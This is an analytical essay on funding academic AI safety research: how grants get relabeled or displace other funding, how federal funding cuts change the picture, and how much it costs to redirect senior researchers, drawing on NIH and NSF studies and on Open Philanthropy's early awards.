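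In a comment on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considered a more extreme case, in which a donor endows a professorship in "AGI safety" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work). He suspected that universities would spend the money on "whatever their professors would have been doing anyway" and work "AGI safety" into press releases and CVs. He contrasted this with a particular project under a particular professor, such as Steinhardt or Russell, which a funder can judge on its merits and compare with projects outside academia.

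Byrnes offered no evidence for the prediction, and a university could use the endowment to hire someone who already works on safety and wouldn't otherwise have found a faculty job. But his reasoning is plausible. An endowment lasts indefinitely, so the donor can't respond to relabeling by declining to renew, and the university chooses who holds the post. The early awards fall between his two cases. Open Philanthropy chose the professors and could stop funding them after a few years, but it did not commit them to particular experiments. Funding a specific project can also fail to change what a lab does, because the lab might have done even an excellent project without the grant.

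### How much safety work academia already does

How much a lab could relabel depends on how much of its ordinary research is relevant to safety. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to estimate this for academic computer science as a whole. Leech calculated the relevant share of AI research as:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of research that aims to make AI more capable, and CS is the fraction of it that also helps with the safety of current systems. S is the share that works directly on current safety, and SL is the fraction of current safety work that would also help with far more advanced systems. The field had perhaps 84,000 to 103,000 academics, so even a small share is many people. Leech then assumed this adjacent work was 80% less useful than research aimed directly at advanced AI.

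If, for example, 1% of the work of 90,000 academics is relevant, that is equivalent to 900 people, or 180 after the discount. By comparison, Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, since late 2018, and knew of 37 who worked on the subject full-time. Leech concluded that academia's contribution was at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated safety community's, but warned that the estimates were very uncertain.

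Several readers thought the discount was too small. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that the core problems need people who are deliberately trying to solve them. He guessed that the dedicated community had done about 70% of the work by value. If 94 people did 70% and the equivalent of 900 academics did the rest, each academic contributed less than 5% as much as a member of that community, so the discount should be more than 95%. Another reader objected that most academic AI research advances capabilities at least as much as safety, so it may not make the world safer on balance. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, pointed out that most causes benefit from related research, so the overlap doesn't necessarily make safety less neglected than other causes.

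If Leech is right, a relabeled project may be quite valuable, but it would have happened without the grant, and a professor who already has a lot of relevant work has more to relabel. If the critics are right, a relabeled project is worth little, and a grant that changes a lab's research question is worth much more. Moving one academic from adjacent work to focused safety research would make that person's work five times as valuable under Leech's discount, and more than twenty times as valuable under Shlegeris's figures. That assumes the academic would be as good at it as the people already in the field, and Shlegeris doubted that most academic supervisors had much insight into long-term safety.

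In a comment, Vojta wondered how much less useful research is when the researcher doesn't have the larger risk in mind, and said the loss could be anywhere from 10% to 98%. If the loss is large, a professor who changes only the motivation in a proposal, but comes to believe it, may make better choices in later experiments, even though the first ones don't change.

### How far safety measures track general capability

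Leech had to guess how much ordinary AI research overlaps with safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured a related overlap by testing whether models' scores on safety tests mostly reflect their general capability. For each of 26 chat models, they statistically combined the results of standard knowledge and reasoning tests into a single capability score. Then they checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety test.

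A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical. Different capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test with a correlation that high measures much the same thing as they do. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. They arranged all scores so that higher means safer.

| Safety test | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
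|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks that try to elicit harmful answers | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
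| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with general capability. On those tests, a lab could report safety progress just by training a more capable model. On the WMDP and sycophancy tests, more capable models did worse.

The name of a research topic often doesn't show which group the topic belongs to. One example is adversarial robustness, which several of the early awards funded. Among image models, success on a set of naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to deliberately altered images had a correlation of −41.8%.

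Calibration, which was on Liang's list as "knowing what you don't know", is similar. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in language models, while a more direct measure of calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. This is because the Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and this term shrinks as accuracy rises. For example, a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time scores about 0.05 (lower is better), even though both are perfectly calibrated. A lab could therefore improve a model's Brier score just by making the model more accurate.

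Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers who want grants have an incentive to present capability work as safety work, but they did not study grants. Their correlations are also across different models, but a professor might test a new safety method on a single model, where general capability can't explain the improvement. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may have changed. The results still suggest that a funder can't rely on a safety test to expose relabeling without checking what the test measures.

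### Relabeling under a Chinese tax break

Nobody seems to have measured how much relabeling safety grants cause, but economists have measured it for a tax break that gave companies a similar incentive. China's InnoCom program cut the income tax rate to 15% for firms that spent a large enough share of their sales on research and development (R&D). The standard rate was 33% before 2008 and 25% afterward. From 2008, large firms had to spend 3% of sales on R&D, medium firms 4% and small firms 6%.

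*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied the tax records of manufacturers. Many firms reported just enough R&D to reach the tax-cut threshold for their size, and their other administrative costs dropped sharply at that threshold. Chinese accounting rules count R&D as an administrative expense, so a firm can easily move office or travel costs into the R&D category. In large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify.

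To estimate how much of the response was real, Chen and colleagues fitted a model of firms' decisions to the data on large firms. Relabeling accounted for an average of 24.2% of participating firms' reported R&D, ranging from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth. But real R&D also grew, by 16.4% at the median firm, so evidence of relabeling doesn't mean that an incentive has failed. These estimates depend on the model, and some of the drop in administrative costs may reflect better bookkeeping or a real shift of resources. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was real, their other results barely changed.

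Firms with the poorest opportunities for research relabeled the most, and the same may be true of professors who want safety money but have few ideas for safety research. The average of 24.2% probably doesn't carry over to labs. Relabeling could be more common there because a professor who calls robustness research safety research may be saying something defensible, whereas a firm that books office costs as research is making a false statement that an auditor might catch. It could also be less common, because China offered its tax break to any firm that met the requirements, while a funder of safety research picks its professors, can read their earlier papers, and doesn't have to renew their grants.

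## What happens to the money a grant frees up

Even when a lab's safety research is genuine, other money might have paid for it. Suppose a professor moves a student who studies adversarial robustness from an NSF grant to a new foundation grant for AI safety. The lab no longer needs about $100,000 a year of NSF money for that student. Displacement occurs when a grant pays for work that other money would have covered, and that money moves to a different use.

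### Where the money can go

The professor may use the freed money to hire another student. If the money is flexible, the new student can work on anything. But if NSF awarded it for robustness research, the new student has to work on robustness, and the lab ends up with an extra safety researcher.

The money can also leave the lab. If a department had been supporting the student through a teaching job, it can give that job to a student in another lab, and the foundation will probably never learn who benefited.

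The professor may instead skip a grant application. Someone who has just received $500,000 for safety has less need to write an NSF proposal for the same amount. At NSF's acceptance rate of about 25%, skipping that proposal costs the lab $125,000 on average, so the safety grant leaves the lab $375,000 better off. A well-known professor probably has better odds. If the chance of success were 60%, the lab would give up $300,000 on average and be only $200,000 better off.

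The professor also saves the time it takes to write the proposal, though that time may have been well spent. In *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, Visentin found that scientists who applied to a Swiss funding program went on to publish more, in more highly cited journals, and to work with a wider network of people, whether or not they won. If the same is true in machine learning, a professor who stops applying loses these benefits as well as the chance at the money.

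When one professor doesn't apply, the agency still has the same budget, so the money goes to a project that would otherwise have just missed the funding cutoff. Whether that helps a safety funder depends on which program the money came from. Some government programs have covered the same topics as the early safety awards. DARPA began Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception in 2019, and NSF opened the $20 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in 2023, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. If a foundation pays for a project that a program like these would otherwise have funded, the professor's lab does no extra safety research, but the program can now support another lab that does. Anyone who studied only the first lab would miss that gain to the field.

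If the professor would otherwise have won money from NSF's general budget for machine learning, the extra project that gets funded could be about almost anything. Much of the government's support for safety topics seems to have come from general budgets like this. For example, NSF, the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research all helped pay for Dragan's work on misspecified objectives.

### Which money can move

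Federal grants are the hardest to redirect. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, is a useful example because most studies of how researchers replace lost grants also concern NIH. Under NIH's *Prior Approval Requirements*, a professor can generally change a project's methods without asking. But NIH must approve any change in the project's scope, meaning its direction, aims or purpose, and it lists a shift from one disease to another as a likely case. A professor also needs approval to cut the time they devote to a project by 25% or more, such as from 20% of their working time to 15%. Moving more than $50,000 into or out of one category of a $200,000 budget may also count as a change of scope.

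These rules still leave the university some discretion. It makes the first judgment about whether a change is big enough to need approval, and under the standard terms it can extend a project once, on its own, by up to 12 months. So if a foundation takes over a student's stipend, the lab may be able to save the federal money and spend it on the same project a year later. The foundation's grant would then have prolonged the federal project, which helps safety only if that project was about safety.

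Professors can move company gifts and discretionary money between projects much more freely. A discretionary account might hold the start-up money a university gave a new professor, the income from an endowed chair, or what is left of old gifts. The professor can usually spend this money on a student in any area. If a lab was already spending $335,000 a year of flexible money on safety, an award the size of Liang's could free up flexible money equal to the whole award.

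Few university researchers have that much. NBER's *Are Federal and Private Research Funding Substitutes?* describes a dataset of more than 235,000 people who received research support at 22 universities between 2001 and 2016. The federal government supplied 82% of the money. A prominent machine learning lab probably gets a larger share from companies, but the split between gifts and contracts for particular projects will vary by professor.

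### What Open Philanthropy knew about Mila and Russell

Open Philanthropy did consider displacement before it made its early awards, though it recorded much more about some recipients than others.

Open Philanthropy considered Mila well funded, but its 2017 account of the award, *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, gives no figures for the institute's other income. Bengio said he could productively use an additional $400,000 a year for safety, and Pineau and Precup said they could use $200,000 between them.

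Bengio's answer doesn't settle how much the grant added. A professor could truthfully say that the lab can use $400,000 a year for safety, even if it would have done $150,000 of that work anyway. The word "additional" may have led Bengio to leave out work he already planned, but Open Philanthropy doesn't say whether it asked him about this. His modest request is somewhat reassuring, since a professor who mainly wanted to free up other money would have had reason to ask for more.

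Open Philanthropy thought Mila had limited ability to use more money. If that was right, freed money was less likely to fund another project inside the lab. A lab that already has about as many students as its professors can supervise is more likely to respond to a new grant by applying for fewer others, which leaves the money from those other grants for other researchers.

For Russell, Open Philanthropy listed the other sources one by one:

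| Source | Amount | Per year | Status in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $340,000 | Not given | Current funding |
| DARPA | $280,000 | Not given | Current funding |
| Leverhulme Trust, a British charity | $1,500,000 over 10 years | $150,000 | Current funding |
| NSF "Expedition" grant | $7–10 million over 10 years | $0.7–1 million | Applied for, no decision yet |
| Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 over 5 years | $1.1 million | New award |

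Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. His existing funding totaled $2.12 million, but most of it was already committed, and the largest part was paid out at only $150,000 a year. Open Philanthropy also knew of no other funder likely to give a substantial amount soon, which supported its view that the center depended on a large new grant.

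The NSF application was the main reason for doubt. If it had succeeded, it would have covered between a third and two-thirds of the center's first year. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because the competition was fierce and NSF would not decide until some months after its January 2017 deadline. Even if Russell had won both grants, the center could probably have used the money, since together they would have come to about $2 million a year, far short of the $7 million he hoped to spend.

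Open Philanthropy seems to have hoped that its grant would attract other money. It estimated a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so the center would probably need about $900,000 a year from elsewhere to reach that level. If other funders moved that money from another subject to safety, the grant's additionality would be well over 100%.

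The case for Russell's grant is therefore much stronger than the case for Bengio's, but it applies only to the center. Russell, Dragan and Abbeel already had labs and could have written some of the same papers without it. Open Philanthropy's information about the budget also came largely from Russell, who may well have been right but had an obvious reason to say the project needed the grant.

### Do researchers replace a grant they fail to get?

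No study seems to have tracked the money that a safety grant frees up in a machine learning lab. But economists have studied the reverse case in medicine, where researchers apply for a grant and don't get it. If unsuccessful applicants soon find the same amount elsewhere, successful ones would probably have done so without the grant, and the grant mostly displaced other funding.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, compared NIH applicants on either side of the funding line. They found that a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Applicants who missed out must therefore still have published around 14 papers. Jacob and Lefgren attribute this partly to many of those applicants finding other money.

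That is plausible, but the number of papers is a poor guide to how much money a lab has. Tham (2020), in *Science, Interrupted*, studied labs that waited more than 30 days for NIH to renew a grant. Labs with only one major NIH grant cut spending by as much as 94%, yet Tham detected no effect on how much researchers published. The estimates were imprecise, and a lab can keep writing up old experiments for some time after the money stops. Still, if spending can fall that far without a clear drop in publications, Jacob and Lefgren's result doesn't show that unsuccessful applicants replaced the money.

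Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared 561 junior scientists who had narrowly won a standard NIH grant with 623 who had narrowly missed one. Over the next five years, those who missed received $0.29 million less per person from NIH. The winners also received more from NSF, and Wang and colleagues found no sign that those who missed had made up the difference from other agencies. They also checked the acknowledgments in some of the scientists' papers and reached the same conclusion.

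This is evidence against displacement, but it is weaker than it first appears. The winners' grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, and the gap between the groups would have been that large if those grants had remained the only difference. The actual gap was less than a quarter of that, probably because many of the scientists who just missed applied to NIH again and won. The figure may also understate the gap, because Wang and colleagues focused on scientists who stayed active at NIH, and a near miss raised the chance of leaving the NIH system permanently by more than 10 percentage points.

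So unsuccessful applicants seem to have replaced most of the money, but from the same agency that had turned them down. A professor whom Open Philanthropy turned down had fewer chances to do this, because no other funder of academic safety research was as large. But the scientists in this study were at the start of their careers, and a senior machine learning professor with friends at technology companies has more places to look for funding.

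### What labs with several grants do

Tham's study is the most relevant to well-funded professors, because it separates labs with one major NIH grant from labs with several. Its accounting records, from 31 universities, cover 362 renewals in labs with one such grant and 687 in labs with more. A little over a fifth of the renewals came late. Tham compared monthly spending in the labs with late renewals to spending in similar labs whose renewals came on time, from a year before the old grant expired to a year after.

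In labs with one grant, spending began to fall about three months before the grant expired and recovered about nine months after. It averaged 26% below normal over the two years. In the month after the grant expired, these labs paid 64% fewer people.

In labs with several grants, total spending hardly changed. These labs paid 19% fewer people that month, but their purchases of supplies and services stayed fairly stable. If a lab with two equal grants lost 94% of its spending on one and changed nothing else, its total spending would fall by 47%. Tham found no drop near that size and concluded that money is fungible across research grants.

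The professors covered a gap in one NIH grant with money from another, despite the rules about scope. One reason may be that two grants to the same lab often support related work, so the lab can reasonably charge a technician or a reagent to either. A machine learning lab with one grant for robustness and another for computer vision is in a similar position.

Tham's study shows that a lab with several grants can shift money between them. Displacement requires this, but the study doesn't prove that a safety grant causes displacement. NIH doesn't choose at random which renewals to delay, and it may process the projects it thinks best first. Tham could see only spending through NIH grants, not any money from the university. Covering a gap of a few months is also different from receiving an extra four-year award. A professor might borrow from one project to keep another going, intending to pay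 it back, but leave both budgets alone when new money arrives.

A later study, *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024), used tax records to follow the people who worked in such labs. In labs with one major grant, a delay made workers 3 percentage points more likely to no longer have a job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. About half of those people seem to have left the country. In labs with several grants, the estimated effect was zero, with a small margin of error.

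Tham and colleagues infer that universities can't fill the gap when a lab's only major grant is late. This suggests that safety grants to such labs displace little university money, since a university that won't pay to keep a team together for a few months probably wouldn't have paid for a new safety project. It also means that freed money can be valuable even if the lab doesn't spend it right away. A professor with spare money when another grant falls through can keep students and staff who would otherwise have left.

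### Could a safety grant pay for capabilities research?

The most serious worry about displacement is that the freed money pays for research that makes AI more capable. A funder who thinks AI is advancing too quickly could then help speed it up.

In the budget model, a grant to the lab that already spent $500,000 a year on safety added $56,000 of safety research and freed $279,000 for other subjects. If half of the freed money went to capabilities research, the grant would pay for about $2.50 of capabilities work for every dollar of added safety work. The grant would then do more good than harm only if a dollar of safety research helped more than about 2.5 times as much as a dollar of capabilities research hurt.

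That condition may be easy to meet. Technology companies spend so much on AI that another $140,000 at a university would rarely change how fast it advances, while safety research is a much smaller field. Many of a lab's other projects, such as medical imaging or the theory of learning, may have little effect on the most capable systems. And if the professor would have found a company to pay for the capabilities work anyway, the freed money didn't cause that work either.

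The professors whom Open Philanthropy chose were unusually influential, and their labs have sometimes changed the field on budgets far smaller than a company's. In 2014 Bengio's lab introduced the attention mechanism, which lets a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input and later became central to large language models. In 2020 Abbeel and two colleagues at Berkeley published a version of the diffusion model that made the method practical for generating images. If a funder picks professors for their talent, the money its grants free up goes to people who are also unusually good at capabilities research.

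I expect the risk to be small for most grants, since few projects of any kind have effects like these. The risk is hardest to dismiss for a lab with a lot of flexible money, an existing safety program and a record of major advances in capabilities.

### How federal cuts change the baseline

A lab that was well funded when it applied for a grant may not stay that way. Quinn reported that by mid-September 2026, NSF had made 6,200 awards in the fiscal year, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. It had committed $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion a year earlier.

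Congress had not cut NSF's research budget by nearly that much. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, shows that the research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, at $7,176.5 million, but that NSF's six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%. Engineering lost 17% and biology 27%. According to a *Nature* report on the causes, summarized by 文 (2026) in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, NSF had moved $1 billion into a central account that its core programs couldn't use, mostly for a program of "major research challenges" in areas such as advanced materials and AI. Machine learning may therefore have lost less than other fields.

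NSF also used to spread many awards over several annual budgets, but now usually pays the full amount at the start. A three-year award of $600,000 once took $200,000 from the first year's budget and now takes all $600,000. This gives the professors who win more security, but it leaves less money for other applicants, so more of them get nothing.

Garisto (2026), in *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*, reported that NSF put new awards to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale on hold in April 2026. The four universities had received 218 new grants in 2024, but only 13 so far in the 2026 fiscal year. Researchers could still spend their existing grants, and in late May NSF removed the hold notices for all but Princeton. A funder who had assessed a Harvard lab's prospects in March would have had to reassess them in May because of the hold, and again in June because it had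 been removed.

When federal money is harder to get, a safety grant displaces less of it. If NSF makes 6,200 awards instead of 10,000 and the number of applications stays the same, a 25% acceptance rate falls to about 15%. Skipping a $500,000 proposal then costs a lab about $75,000 on average instead of $125,000. The older NIH studies may likewise overstate displacement today, because they describe a time when rejected applicants had a better chance on their next try. According to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), NIH spent its whole budget in 2025 and 2026 but made fewer awards each year and took longer to issue them.

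Private money is unlikely to fill the gap left by federal cuts. In the 22-university dataset, private funding rose when federal funding fell, but made up only part of the loss. URA (2026), reporting on a forum about philanthropy and university research, concludes that philanthropy can't replace federal funding at scale. In computing, a federal cut of just over 4% would exceed everything nonprofits gave in 2024.

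These cuts also make a grant's effect easy to misread. Suppose a lab has three students working on safety with $300,000 a year from NSF. The NSF grant ends, the professor can't renew it, and a foundation replaces it with the same amount. If the professor had no other way to pay the students, the research would have stopped without the foundation's money, so the grant's additionality is 100%. But the grant can appear to have changed nothing, because the same three students are doing the same work as the year before.

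The effect is smaller if the lab has flexible money and cuts everything in proportion. If the lab with $500,000 of safety work lost half of its $3 million budget, it would spend $250,000 on safety without the grant and $335,000 with it. The grant would add $85,000, or 25% of its value, compared with 17% before the cuts. The professor would also have students on other projects who were losing funding, and so would have a stronger reason to move every flexible dollar out of safety and to describe as much existing work as possible as safety research.

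## What it costs to change a senior researcher's direction

A funder could avoid most relabeling and displacement by paying a professor to study something the lab would not otherwise study. But senior professors have spent years becoming good at their current subject, and they may want a lot of money to leave it.

The best estimate of this cost comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH grant competitions to measure how much funding it takes to get scientists to change what they work on.

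### How Myers priced a change of topic

Most NIH applicants choose their own projects, but NIH also issues calls for research on specific topics. Each call sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children, as Myers explains in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*. Scientists can apply to a call, enter the ordinary competition or do neither. If they apply to calls far from their own work only when those calls are well funded, the extra money is a measure of how costly they find the move.

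To measure how far a call is from a scientist's past work, Myers compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier publications. The online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* sets out the method, which comes from a system for finding related articles in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Each topic j receives a weight w in each document x, and the similarity of two documents a and b is the sum, over all topics, of the two weights multiplied together:

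w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

Here λ depends on how often the topic appears in the document, and f is how common the topic is across all documents. A shared term counts 100 times as much as a shared term that is 100 times more common. A call and a paper that both mention Zika often therefore get a high score, while sharing the word "cell" adds little to it.

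Myers then modeled each scientist's chance of applying to each call:

chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × money + δ × expected rivals

Money here means the call's total budget. The equation also includes how many rivals a scientist expects, because a larger budget attracts more applicants, and a scientist who cares about money might still skip a big call for fear of losing. Scientists' expectations can't be observed, so Myers estimated them by predicting every other scientist's chance of applying, based on the call's size and that scientist's closeness to it, and adding up the chances. Without this step, money appears to matter about 40% less in one version of the analysis.

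If a funding call moves one unit further from a scientist's past work, its budget has to grow by σ/φ to keep that scientist equally likely to apply.

### What the scientists did

The data contain 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a funding call, and the scientist applied in about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs. The table shows how many more applications there were per 10,000 pairs when a call was one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference) closer to the scientist's work, or offered one standard deviation more money. Each row uses a different measure of closeness.

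| How Myers measured closeness | Extra applications if the call is closer | Extra applications if the call is richer |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar paper, last five years | 17.5 | 4.1 |
| Median paper, whole career | 15.1 | 4.7 |
| Average over all papers, whole career | 20.0 | 4.8 |
| Most similar paper, whole career | 23.5 | 4.2 |

A scientist's closeness to the call matters three to six times as much as money in every row, and it matters most for the scientists who are already nearest. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the closest 1% of scientists had roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile had.

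Myers concludes that it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to move a scientist's next project one standard deviation further from their previous work. That shift is small enough that an outsider might not notice it. For a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, the nearer project might be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, while the project one standard deviation further away might be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, still tested in rhesus monkeys.

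Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, estimates an elasticity of about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding produces about a 1% change in direction. At that rate, a 30% change would take 300% more money, or four times the original amount. Myers estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change, and notes that none of NIH's common grants pays that much.

These estimates may be too high for topics that scientists like. NIH staff told Myers that they often use calls to fill "portfolio gaps", subjects on which NIH has no active grants. If scientists had avoided those subjects because they seemed dull or unpromising, some of the $4 million compensates them for working on an unappealing topic rather than for learning a new one. A safety funder in 2017 probably had to compensate researchers for both, since many in machine learning then thought the subject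 too speculative.

### What happened to the winners

A high price doesn't show that the money changes anything once a scientist has won it. Winners may be better scientists than losers, or more interested in the topic. Myers dealt with this by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed for reasons unrelated to their work. NIH's reviewers score a proposal against others from the same branch of science, but the proposal competes for money with others sent to the same institute, such as the National Cancer Institute. One of two equally good proposals can therefore fail because its institute had a tighter budget that year.

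Myers studied 4,949 applications to funding calls and found that winning a grant led scientists to publish more, and to publish work closer to the call's aims. NIH classed only about a fifth of the applicants as new investigators, so the result is relevant to senior professors.

Both effects faded after four to five years. The awards' average size suggests that they lasted nearly five years, so the scientists seem to have moved back toward their old interests at about the time the money ran out. In the 2024 lecture, however, Myers says that redirections persist. The two statements may describe the same results, because the published analysis follows applicants for only five years. A four-year change could be called persistent because it outlasts the first few papers, even though a funder who hoped to redirect a whole career would consider it temporary.

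Directed funding looks better in the published paper than it does from the $4 million figure alone. Myers found that the scientists who pursue these grants may be productive enough to more than offset the extra cost.

### Setting the price beside a safety award

Percy Liang's four-year award, at about $335,000 a year, totaled about a third of the $4 million. It was closer in size to an ordinary NIH grant, which averaged about $400,000 in its first year in Myers's data. If a professor would work on a nearby topic for $335,000 a year, the fourfold figure implies that a topic one standard deviation further away would take about $1.34 million a year.

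The comparison is rough, partly because the two percentages measure different things. Myers's 30% is how much a new project differs from the scientist's old ones, while Liang's 20% is the share of his research time he planned to give to safety. A professor could spend a fifth of their research time on something completely unfamiliar, or all of it on something slightly new.

The $4 million is also an expected sum, so it already accounts for the chance of not winning the award. With even odds, the award itself would have to be $8 million. Open Philanthropy picked the professors it wanted, so they probably had a much better chance of being funded than someone applying to an NIH call.

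The most important difference is who receives the offer. Myers's estimate covers the whole range of scientists who might have applied, most of whom did research far from the topic of any given call for proposals. Open Philanthropy went to professors who already worked near the topics it cared about, so $335,000 could easily have been enough to change their direction. But their labs were also more likely to have done the work anyway. A professor who readily accepts a safety grant may do so because it requires little change.

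A project close to a lab's existing work isn't always one the lab had planned, though. Levine and Dragan's 2017 plan raised new questions about robots that they could study mostly with skills and equipment they already had. Based on Myers's figures, a $335,000 award is most likely to lead to changes of this size. Larger changes may depend on the graduate students the award pays for, who have less expertise to give up.

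### Whether machine learning is different

Myers notes that single pieces of wet-lab equipment often cost more than $100,000. Machine learning professors don't need a wet lab, and they can use the same processors to train a model for a safety experiment or for almost anything else. But Myers also lists other things that make it hard for medical researchers to change direction, including their preferences, social pressures and the way past work limits which new ideas they notice. These apply to machine learning professors too.

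Research topics in the field also change quickly. At the conferences it covered, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted fewer than 340 papers a year on language models through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Over that period, work on neural machine translation stayed flat at ACL, the main conference on language processing. But a field can change much faster than the people in it, because new students write many of the papers. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of first-time authors at ACL's conferences had been growing exponentially since the mid-2010s.

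Studies that follow individuals find less movement. *Analysis of Computer Science Communities Based on DBLP* (2010) examined 2,623 computer scientists with careers of at least ten years. About 71% had published in more than one of 14 areas, but they typically did so from the start of their careers and averaged only 2.2 areas. *Mapping Research Trajectories* (2022), which looked at machine learning, found that many researchers changed focus in their early years and some kept following popular topics, while those in image recognition rarely left for unrelated areas. These observations come from selected careers, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

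*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) found a larger shift among active language researchers, whose share of papers at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. But a researcher can send the same kind of paper to a different conference, so this may be mostly a change of audience.

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) covers physicists and computer scientists. Those who switched topics more often in the first 12 years of their careers published less and received fewer citations per paper. Switching may not be the cause, since weaker researchers may switch more because their first topic went badly.

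Hill, Yin and colleagues reduce this problem in *The pivot penalty in research* by comparing papers by the same person. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each paper's references had moved from those in the author's previous three years of work. Entering a new broad field raised the average from about 0.5 to 0.7, and an increase of that size was associated with about a 40% lower chance of writing a paper among the most-cited 5% in its field and year. The larger computer science fields showed the usual penalty, but three small ones did not. The measure is less reliable in computer science because the data list each year's conference as a new journal, so authors can appear to have changed direction when they have not.

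A funder may not mind if a safety paper gets few citations. The professor probably will, and so will students who need jobs.

Changing direction may be getting easier. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied a similar measure to 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine. Among established scientists, the average change in direction rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while it hardly moved among junior ones. Language models can help an expert learn another field's vocabulary, methods and code, which would explain the timing. But the scientists whose writing showed the most signs of AI use were already more exploratory before these tools spread, and Zheng and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the increase.

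A prominent machine learning professor also has good alternatives to a restricted grant, so a funder has to offer more. A company may offer a job or consulting work, or fund research the lab already does. The professors who stay at universities despite such offers may be the ones who care most about choosing their own topics. An extra $335,000 that they can't take home, tied to a subject they didn't choose, may not appeal to them much.

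Seniority can also make researchers less likely to change direction. Gautheron (2023) studied 2,195 high-energy physicists between 2000 and 2019 and found that the effort of learning a new area affected where they moved. Physicists with more power in their professional networks kept more stable research agendas, while those with more diverse connections changed more. If machine learning is similar, the influence that makes a professor attractive to a funder may also make them harder to redirect.

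### Money or persuasion

Senior researchers may change direction mainly because an argument or an event convinces them, and look for money afterward. Myers's figures give this view some support, since a 30% change in direction was common in the data even though no common NIH grant paid $4 million. Some of those who changed may have found it unusually easy, but others probably did so because an old idea had failed or a better one had appeared.

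Scientists also change direction in response to events that bring them no grant. Myers cites two studies by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues in which people from neighboring fields moved into particular areas of research after retractions and the early deaths of scientists removed barriers to entry. In 2020 COVID-19 drew researchers from many subjects, and Hill and colleagues counted about 95,500 papers on it that year. These papers were less likely than others to acknowledge a funder, however far the researchers had moved from their earlier work. New grants may not have had time to produce papers by then. Many of the researchers were presumably using staff and equipment that older grants had paid for, but they changed topic without waiting for a funder to pay for the change.

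The history of safety funding includes similar cases. Stuart Russell was warning publicly about the risks of advanced AI in 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy funded his center at Berkeley. Yoshua Bengio has said that ChatGPT's release in late 2022 led him to turn his research toward the dangers of AI. Open Philanthropy had funded his lab more than five years earlier. That award may have made him more willing to take the dangers seriously, but it had not been enough to make them his main concern.

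But funders have changed what whole fields do. Some of the 26 language researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues recalled that DARPA once gave out "patient money" with no required deliverables. One said that Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, made funding conditional on yearly performance measurements. Tests with numerical scores came to dominate the field, though other interviewees thought the field had needed such tests anyway as it grew. DARPA could also set terms for many labs at once, which a foundation with a handful of awards can't do.

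Funders may find it easier to change what researchers propose than what they publish. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared European Union and NIH programs and found that they clearly changed the mix of funded projects but had more moderate effects on the publications that followed.

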